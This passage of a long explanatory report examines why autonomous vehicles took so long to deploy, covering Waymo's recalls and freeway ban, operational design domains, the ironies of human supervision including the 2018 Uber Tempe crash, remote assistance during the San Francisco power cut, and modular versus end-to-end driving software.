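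In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to determine whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. It did so because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so later changes may have worked, but the review is still open.

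School buses are an odd example of a rare event. The Autopian called them possibly the most consistent and distinctive type of vehicle on the road. Koopman's answer is that an event counts as rare if the training data contained too little of it, however common it looks to a human observer. That seems right as a definition, but it doesn't fully explain this case, because by Waymo's account the cars did not have this fault before August. Calculations based on the tail of rare events hold only if engineers remove hazards without adding any, and here they added one while improving something else.

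Floods are a better example of a rare event. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep, but the car only slowed down. Floodwater swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed a recall in May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

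The stopgap failed on May 20, when another empty car drove into a flooded Atlanta street and got stuck for about an hour, according to local news reports cited in *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026). In *Waymo Halts Robotaxis in 5 Cities as Flood Patch Fails in Atlanta*, Park (2026) blames weather-service alerts that came too late. That is a plausible weakness, since a street can flood before anyone issues a warning. Waymo had already paused service in San Antonio, and it now paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston too. Nashville soon followed, bringing the total to six cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

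The third recall, in November 2026, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A car might stop correctly for an officer's signal but not stay stopped, according to NHTSA's notice, as summarized in Jiemian News' *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the recall after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The recall covers software older than a September 17 update, and Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6. The cars have had the complete fix for only a month, too little time to show that it works.

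An officer who disappears behind a truck is only one variation. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* lists others: someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light, or an officer sends it down a detour onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Human drivers mostly handle these situations because they understand why the person is standing there. A car with more general knowledge might handle them too, but Waymo's cars did not do so reliably.

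The known harm in these cases was small. The cars hit no one while passing the school buses that led to the recall, and both flooded cars were empty. Waymo points out that a car passing a bus can still detect and avoid children, and says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. So a car can fail in strange ways and still be safe on average. Koopman's reply is "Getting lucky doesn't scale." The warning is fair for school buses in particular, because cars can make many illegal passes without harm before a child runs into the road during one.

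### Looking for rare events before they happen

Companies can create dangerous situations in a simulator as often as they like, instead of waiting for each one to turn up on the road. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, built a framework that tests an entire driving system this way. It uses a statistical method called importance sampling, which simulates dangerous events much more often than they really occur and then corrects the result for how rare they are. Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 miles. If engineers simulate this 1,000 times and their car crashes five times, they can estimate that it would crash for this reason once in 20 million miles of real driving.

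The estimate is only as good as the assumed frequency and the simulated behavior of the other driver. Koopman listed a more basic weakness in 2018, which is that a simulator "Only tests things you have thought of!" An engineer who never thinks of an officer vanishing behind a truck will not simulate one. A driving scene also has too many variables for a company to try every combination. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies the number of variables, together with the rarity of dangerous events, as the root cause of the long-tail problem.

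Passing the same simulations repeatedly is weak evidence of reliability. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) compare this to the "pesticide paradox" in software testing. Developers fix the bugs that a set of tests finds, so the bugs that remain are the ones those tests can't find, including bugs that differ only slightly from those already fixed.

Data from cars on the road can reveal hazards nobody thought of. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus incident on September 22, 2025, though the car had received no citation, and eight weeks later every car had new software. Human drivers don't learn from each other's mistakes nearly that fast. A larger fleet encounters more hazards but also finds them sooner. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires this kind of feedback from the field, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains.

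A car has to meet a hazard before the company can train on it, and for a severe hazard that may mean a serious crash. Koopman notes that aviation did not become safe by waiting for planes to crash. He wants companies to act the first time they see an edge case, before it becomes an embarrassing news story. Even then, a single event may not provide enough training data, and more data may not help. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. Artificially generated examples might fill some gaps, but he expects them to miss many rare events because the generator also learns from common ones.

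Koopman thinks companies need to catch only enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk. He estimates that even this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. His estimate, like Karpathy's rule, is a matter of judgment, and companies learn much faster from a fleet that drives millions of miles a week than they did from the test fleets of 2018. In the meantime, an operator can keep its cars away from hazards they can't handle, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads in April and with freeways in November.

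## How did limiting where the cars drive make them workable?

An operator narrows its cars' operational design domain (ODD) to keep them away from hazards they can't handle. The best-known limit is the geofence, a mapped boundary that the cars will not cross on their own. Other limits cover road type, speed, weather and time of day.

### What an ODD contains

Waymo has to file its operational design domain (ODD) with the state of California, so outsiders can read it. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* describes the ODD under which Waymo got permission in August 2023 to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes a much larger one.

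| Condition | ODD in 2023 | ODD in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Large parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |
| Roads | Roads with speed limits up to 65 mph | All roads, including freeways, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Weather | Bad weather, including rain and fog | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
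| Time | Day and night | Day and night |

Most of the growth was in area, because the other conditions were already broad in 2023. Waymo's filed ODD allowed its cars to drive at 65 mph that year, but Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025. An operator can set much tighter limits than the ODD it has filed, and Waymo tells the state that it may change the limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example by restricting them at certain hours or around certain road features.

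*Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, also requires an operator to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the ODD. The operator must list the conditions in which the cars can't drive reliably, describe what they do when they encounter one, and send local authorities a list of every public road the cars will use.

A car can easily check limits on place and time because it tracks both, and its software can exclude routes that cross the geofence. Weather is harder, because it changes during a trip and the car has to estimate its severity. Waymo's cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, and California requires operators to explain how they identify weather bad enough to stop for. The hardest conditions to detect are unmapped ones, such as a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

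Staff can change the limits while the cars are on the road. Since July 2026, operators of Level 4 cars in California have had to certify that they can respond within two minutes when emergency officials ask them to keep cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire.

A car outside its limits has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop. California asks operators to explain how a failing car will move clear of traffic where practicable, or keep going until it reaches a place where it can stop under control. Waymo described a simple version in 2018, according to CDRinfo, in which a test car that couldn't interpret a situation would stop safely until it could.

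When a self-driving car is unsure what to do, stopping is usually safer than guessing, but a stopped car can obstruct other traffic. San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco and warning that Waymo's cars could block streets or trolley tracks, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

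### Why a boundary helps

A geofence lets a fleet gain extensive experience of a small number of streets. Koopman's billion test miles would amount to only about 25 round trips on every road in the world, but 250,000 on every street in a zone with 2,000 miles of streets. The fleet would pass a confusing junction every day that a car driving all over the country might encounter only once.

The operator can also map those streets in detail beforehand, recording lanes, signals and speed limits. The car then has less to work out as it drives, though it still has to detect what has changed since the last update. California requires operators to certify that they have a process for updating their maps continually as streets change.

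Keeping to slower streets gives a car more time to react and makes its mistakes less harmful. At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet a second, compared with 37 feet at 25 mph, and has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy. Stopping in a traffic lane is also less dangerous on a city street, because drivers there expect vehicles to stop.

Mild weather helps in a similar way. Snow hides lane markings and reduces grip, but widespread snow rarely settles in Los Angeles or San Francisco, so Waymo avoids both problems there with almost no loss of service. In Denver, where Waymo opened in September 2026, avoiding snow would shut the service on some winter days.

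Keeping the cars in a compact zone, such as a city, also lets one crew look after many of them. Remote assistance can come from anywhere, but someone nearby still has to tow a car out of a flood. If Waymo put each of its 4,488 cars in a different town, it would need thousands of local crews.

Confining a car to a zone limits which streets it drives on much more than it limits what can happen on them. Waymo's failures with school buses, floods and police hand signals all happened inside its zones. Suppose half of a car's failures come from unusual places and half from events that could happen on any street. If engineers learned every street in the zone perfectly, the car would go only twice as far between failures, an improvement of about a third of a nine.

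### Adding a city, a road type or snow

Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments, but it repeats some of the work for each one. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), its team studies local driving conditions and updates the software before the cars drive in a new area. The team also identifies local traffic laws and builds them into the system, then validates the system again before taking the driver out.

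Under California's 2026 rules, an operator that wants to add an area must submit an updated safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the cars are safe enough, and drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). A newcomer needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before it can offer a driverless service, according to Inside Global Tech. The lower requirement for expansion reflects an assumption that some of a system's abilities carry over from one place to another.

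In the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove 25,000 miles about every 65 minutes. A 25,000-mile test has a 2.5% chance of encountering a hazard that occurs once in a million miles. Such a test can reveal that the cars misread a local type of traffic signal, but for rare hazards the operator has to rely on its experience elsewhere.

Adding a new type of road probably requires more new work than adding another city. On a freeway the car has to see farther ahead, merge at speed and find somewhere safe to stop, and Waymo tested on freeways for years before it carried the public on them. Snow would be an even larger change, because engineers would have to check the sensors in falling snow and the brakes on ice, and the car would have to stay in its lane when snow covered the lines.

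It is hard to tell whether each new city has taken less time than the last. The best-documented dates are for the Public Utilities Commission's approvals, which Waymo needs as well as the DMV's before it can carry paying passengers in a new part of California.

| Main area added | Waymo applied | Commission approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
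| Parts of the Los Angeles area | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| San Diego, Sacramento and other areas | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

The approvals did not get steadily faster. The last application also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, and the commission stopped to ask how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. These are waiting times for permits, so they are weak evidence about the engineering. In San Diego, the cars were probably ready before the commission approved the service. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo planned to welcome riders there in mid-2026, and it opened 18 days after the approval.

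Waymo is adding cities faster than it used to. Nearly three years passed between its public opening near Phoenix and its permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. In September 2026, it opened in three metropolitan areas on one day. This doesn't necessarily mean each city takes less time to prepare, because a company with more money and staff can prepare several at once.

### The freeway test

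Freeways were a harder test of the method because they added a different kind of driving. By 2026, Waymo offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The first known trouble was in Phoenix, where a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters that "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

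Waymo gave two explanations in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Some cars may not have recognized the construction zone. Others may have given too much priority to avoiding a different hazard. For example, a car might move into a closed lane to avoid a merging truck.

In June, Waymo recalled the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a closed lane. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, though Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, says passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

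Even after the fix, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more times on November 9, Rivers reports. On November 5, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back. The car briefly went onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

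California's DMV can restrict a permit when it finds an "imminent hazard", and on November 11 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, although it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, and it still has no final fix. No one was hurt in the 11 autumn incidents, and none of the cars hit anything.

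The June software seems to have helped little. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the autumn count was 11 in 40 days. The comparison is rough, because freeway mileage may have differed between the two periods, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The November recall covers both generations of the driving system, although InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* had predicted in June that the new Ojai vans would avoid the problem because they use the newer one.

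Planned roadworks are easier to deal with because an operator can mark them on a map before the cars set out. The operator can't do that for a closure it hasn't heard about, or for a police officer who decides to slow all the traffic on a freeway. The car then has to interpret what its sensors detect, as it would on an unmapped road.

For now, Waymo's remedy is to shrink the ODD by keeping its cars off freeways. It could do this quickly across the whole fleet without first finding the fault, much as a company can narrow the tasks it gives a software agent. The restriction protects freeway workers from the cars, and Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. But the cars are no better at recognizing a closed lane, and they can still encounter roadworks on city streets.

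The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways. It has given no date for their return, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### Does a geofence lead to full autonomy?

Waymo describes its approach as "incremental expansion". On this view, a company reaches full autonomy by making its cars reliable in one area, then adding areas and conditions until few remain excluded. The record on city streets supports this fairly well. Between March 2025 and January 2026, Waymo added large areas to its California operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. Waymo says it changed none of the other conditions in the filing. It has also opened in more than a dozen other metropolitan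 areas, which it could hardly have done if its cars had only memorized San Francisco.

Skeptics argue that the geofence hides how little the cars can do outside familiar conditions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving", because people still do a lot behind the scenes. The freeway record supports the skeptics. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes even after years of testing, a permit and a software fix designed for that problem. Its 2026 filing listed freeways and all speed limits within the ODD, so a reader would have overestimated what the cars could safely do.

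The size of a zone is a poor measure of a car's ability, because a street may lie outside the boundary for reasons other than that the cars would fail there. Regulators may not have approved it, or too few people may be willing to pay for rides. A better measure would be how much new engineering and testing each added city needs. If that amount falls toward zero, the geofence mostly reflects permits and business decisions. The freeway episode suggests that a new type of road still needs a lot of engineering and testing.

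Tesla has long argued that companies shouldn't have to add cities one at a time. People can drive in a town they have never visited, so a system that has learned from enough driving in enough places should be able to do the same without a detailed map of each city. Tesla's customers already use its driver assistance on roads across the country, which gives the company far more varied examples than it would get from a taxi fleet in a few cities. If the approach works, a new city should need little preparation.

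Tesla's driverless taxis also stay inside geofences, and the company plans the same limit for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. Tesla may simply be cautious, and it could widen the zones quickly if the cars do well. For now, its system can drive almost anywhere outside those zones only because the customer is responsible for catching its mistakes.

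## Why could a human supervisor not cover the gap?

Many companies planned to release a car that drove well most of the time, rely on a human to catch its mistakes, and remove the human once the mistakes were rare enough. But people get worse at catching mistakes as the mistakes become rarer, and the plan assumed they would stay equally good at it.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant because its human operators seem unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over when it fails.

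Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing, and a driver who looks up from a phone may have one second to find out. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

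Attention is the most basic difficulty. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

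If a driver pays less attention as the car improves, the lapse can undo the engineers' progress. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and its busy driver misses one in 100, so a mistake goes uncorrected every 1,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five. Now a mistake goes uncorrected every 500 miles, which makes the better car twice as dangerous. If the driver keeps missing one in five, the engineers have to make the original car more than twenty times as reliable before car and driver together are safer than they were at first. A programmer who approves a software agent's changes all day could have the same problem.

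Bainbridge also suggested that a system should shut itself down when stopping is simple and causes little disruption, which is roughly what a driverless car does when it pulls over. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

### Drivers who were supposed to watch

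When Google let employees use a highway-driving system on their commutes in 2013, some stopped watching the road. Google had told them to watch it at all times and warned them that cameras would record them. The cameras recorded people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Google gave up on driver assistance and decided to develop only cars that needed no driver. It released anecdotes from the trial but no counts, so we don't know how often people stopped watching. But these employees knew they were on camera, and ordinary customers seem unlikely to watch the road more closely.

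Making people look at the road doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable driving system. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes either.

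Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not realize they had to act. A test track may exaggerate the effect, since people might assume researchers would not let them hit anything. The result is still strong evidence that a camera pointed at the driver's eyes cannot guarantee good supervision.

Other experiments suggest that drivers also struggle when a system fails without warning, and that they don't stay cautious for long after a failure. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, 2020) found that response times to steering failures depended on the severity of the failure and how mentally busy the driver was. Their model predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible situations. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (*How Can I Trust You?*, 2025) tested a Level 3 system in a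 simulator. Drivers trusted it less immediately after a failure, but their trust later recovered completely.

Tesla's customers have supervised cars on a much larger scale. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 that reportedly involved Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA had enough detail on 109 crashes to work out when the hazard came into view. In 59 of these, it was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten.

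These numbers show that many drivers were not supervising Autopilot the way it required. They don't compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, so they don't show that it made driving more dangerous overall. Inattention is only part of the explanation. *Preface to the Special Issue*, which introduces a collection of research on driver monitoring, reports that people using Level 2 systems also commonly misunderstand what the system can do or lose track of which mode it is in.

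In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars and sent them a software update that added suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention and made warnings more prominent. In April 2024, NHTSA began to review whether the update was adequate. Cars that had received it had continued to crash, and drivers could easily reverse part of it.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes. The agency asked, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. It still sells Full Self-Driving, which does more of the driving and leaves the supervisor even less to do. Juries have had to divide the blame for crashes between Tesla and its drivers.

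### Tempe, March 18, 2018

The supervisor in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg was a paid, trained safety driver rather than a customer. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents.

Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a wide road at night. Uber's software could classify people as pedestrians, but its engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing.

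| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Traveling at 44 mph | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
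| 2.6 | Software classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
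| 0.02 | Car is traveling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun. If a crash was unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

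Even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for braking to prevent the crash, because the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. The safety driver could have prevented it only by already watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down toward the console 34% of the time. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same section of road, and nothing happened. She had also already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she had little reason to expect anything to happen on the second lap.

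Uber had removed several protections that might have caught her lapse:

- In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one. A new tablet had made it simpler to log events, and using one person per car let Uber put more cars on the road.
- Its software switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided Herzberg in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.
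- Its supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that filmed safety drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, so it knew about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's video.

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with complacency as contributing causes. In 2019, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

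*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people blame supervisors for crashes the supervisors could not reasonably have avoided. The Tempe crash fits this argument only partly, because Vasquez broke a clear rule against using a phone. But Uber gave one person a task at which the NTSB says humans are "very poor", then removed the backups and seldom checked whether she was doing it.

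### When supervision works

Safety drivers have a much better record than Tempe suggests. Waymo covered most of its first 10 million miles with them. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), although that total includes tests with no one at the wheel.

Uber's record before the Tempe crash was not terrible. Between September 2016 and that crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. In one, it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, the operator hit a parked car while avoiding oncoming traffic.

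Safety drivers are better placed than customers to supervise the car. They are trained, they don't have to get anywhere, and their employer can watch them and fire them. A prototype also makes more mistakes than a finished product, which gives them practice at intervening. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, turned Volvo's automatic braking back on and limited speeds to 25 mph. These precautions make sense for a test, but a taxi service that kept them would need two employees in each car instead of one.

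Cameras that monitor attention are a cheaper way to improve supervision. They can catch a driver who is watching television or asleep, and one might have saved Herzberg if it had sounded an alarm whenever Vasquez looked down for more than a couple of seconds. But they can't detect when a driver sees an obstacle and assumes the car will deal with it.

Reversing the roles may be more promising, with the person driving and the computer stepping in when the person makes a mistake. Volvo's emergency braking worked this way, and a computer doesn't get bored while it waits. But the person still has to drive the whole trip, so this makes driving safer without making the car autonomous.

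### What remote staff do

Driverless services have no supervisor in the car, but remote assistants can help when the software can't determine whether a road is closed or how to get around an obstacle. Seven companies described their assistants' powers in replies to Senator Edward Markey, and those powers differ. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, said its assistants can only give information and advice. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

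Tesla said in its reply that its staff can also drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they never drive it above 10 mph. Waymo told Markey that it does not use remote driving. It has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

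Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave a rare staffing figure of about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Chinese regulators long required roughly one for every three cars, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule.

Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If a taxi driver averages 20 mph, each agent supported as much driving as 17 taxi drivers. The agents also did not watch the cars continuously. Waymo says they answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool to wait for the next one.

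It is much less clear how often the cars need remote agents. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's later figure of about four instances of remote help per hundred Waymo rides gives some idea. At February's 400,000 weekly rides, that rate would mean fewer than two instances per agent per hour. The total number of requests is probably much higher, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

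The companies also told Markey that their cars can reject dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the Waymo car in Austin acted on a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus. The car had requested help because its software could not answer the question, so it had little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that a car would wait at the intersection until it got an answer.

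This worked for several hours. The first signals went dark at about noon, and Waymo saw no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to confuse stops with cars when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

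The stalled Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Requests for help bunched together, and each car that waited for an answer could hold up others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The total amount of work doesn't look overwhelming. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had taken an agent half a minute, that would have been about 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. Waymo has not published the number of requests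 or how many agents were working, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of staff.

A small team can look after a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". But the software's design may also have been at fault, because Waymo had made the cars wait for a confirmation that most of them probably didn't need. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution in its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

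### Was the person moved or removed?

Waymo's cars mostly drive themselves. With one agent for every 43 cars, the agents can't be driving them all, and the cars have to avoid collisions without waiting for an answer. But when a car can't interpret a situation, a person may still do it, and the power cut showed how badly the service can work when that person is slow to respond. Karpathy told Patel that companies had in a sense moved the person out of sight instead of removing them, which is mostly wrong about the driving but closer to the truth about interpreting situations.

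The new arrangement avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Nobody has to watch an uneventful road, because the car alerts an agent. But an agent who joins for a few seconds has to answer while knowing little about what happened before.

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's software got Herzberg's path wrong for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision. It would have sent no request to a remote assistant during that time, and afterward there was too little time to send one and get an answer.

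After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark intersections with fewer requests for human checks. It also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. The first change makes another traffic jam less likely, but a person now checks fewer of the cars' decisions, so a car that misreads a dark intersection is more likely to drive through before anyone has looked.

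## Would a different software design have been faster?

Most companies that began in the 2010s split driving into separate tasks and built software for each one. Tesla, the British start-up Wayve and others now train one large network to do nearly all of the driving, hoping to reach full autonomy sooner. If they are right, an outdated design caused part of the long wait, and the wait would be weaker evidence about how long other kinds of AI will take to become autonomous.

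### One cyclist, two designs

Suppose a self-driving car on a city street is following a cyclist who is about to swing left around a double-parked van.

The older design, a modular pipeline, has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a stationary van and a cyclist moving at 12 mph. The prediction software estimates where each object will go, and might give an 80% chance that the cyclist moves left. *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes two steps in planning. Behavioral planning decides what to do, such as wait behind the cyclist, and trajectory planning calculates the exact path and speed. The control software then brakes and steers to follow that path.

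If the car passes the cyclist too closely, engineers can look at what each part produced, find the part that failed and fix it without changing the others. They can also write a safety rule directly into the planner, such as always leaving three feet of space.

But engineers have to decide in advance what each part passes to the next. If the planner receives only each object's type, position and speed, it can't use the fact that a cyclist just looked over her shoulder. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, warn that such interfaces may adapt badly to new environments because engineers often design them for particular scenarios. Uber's software in Tempe had a fault of this kind when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions.

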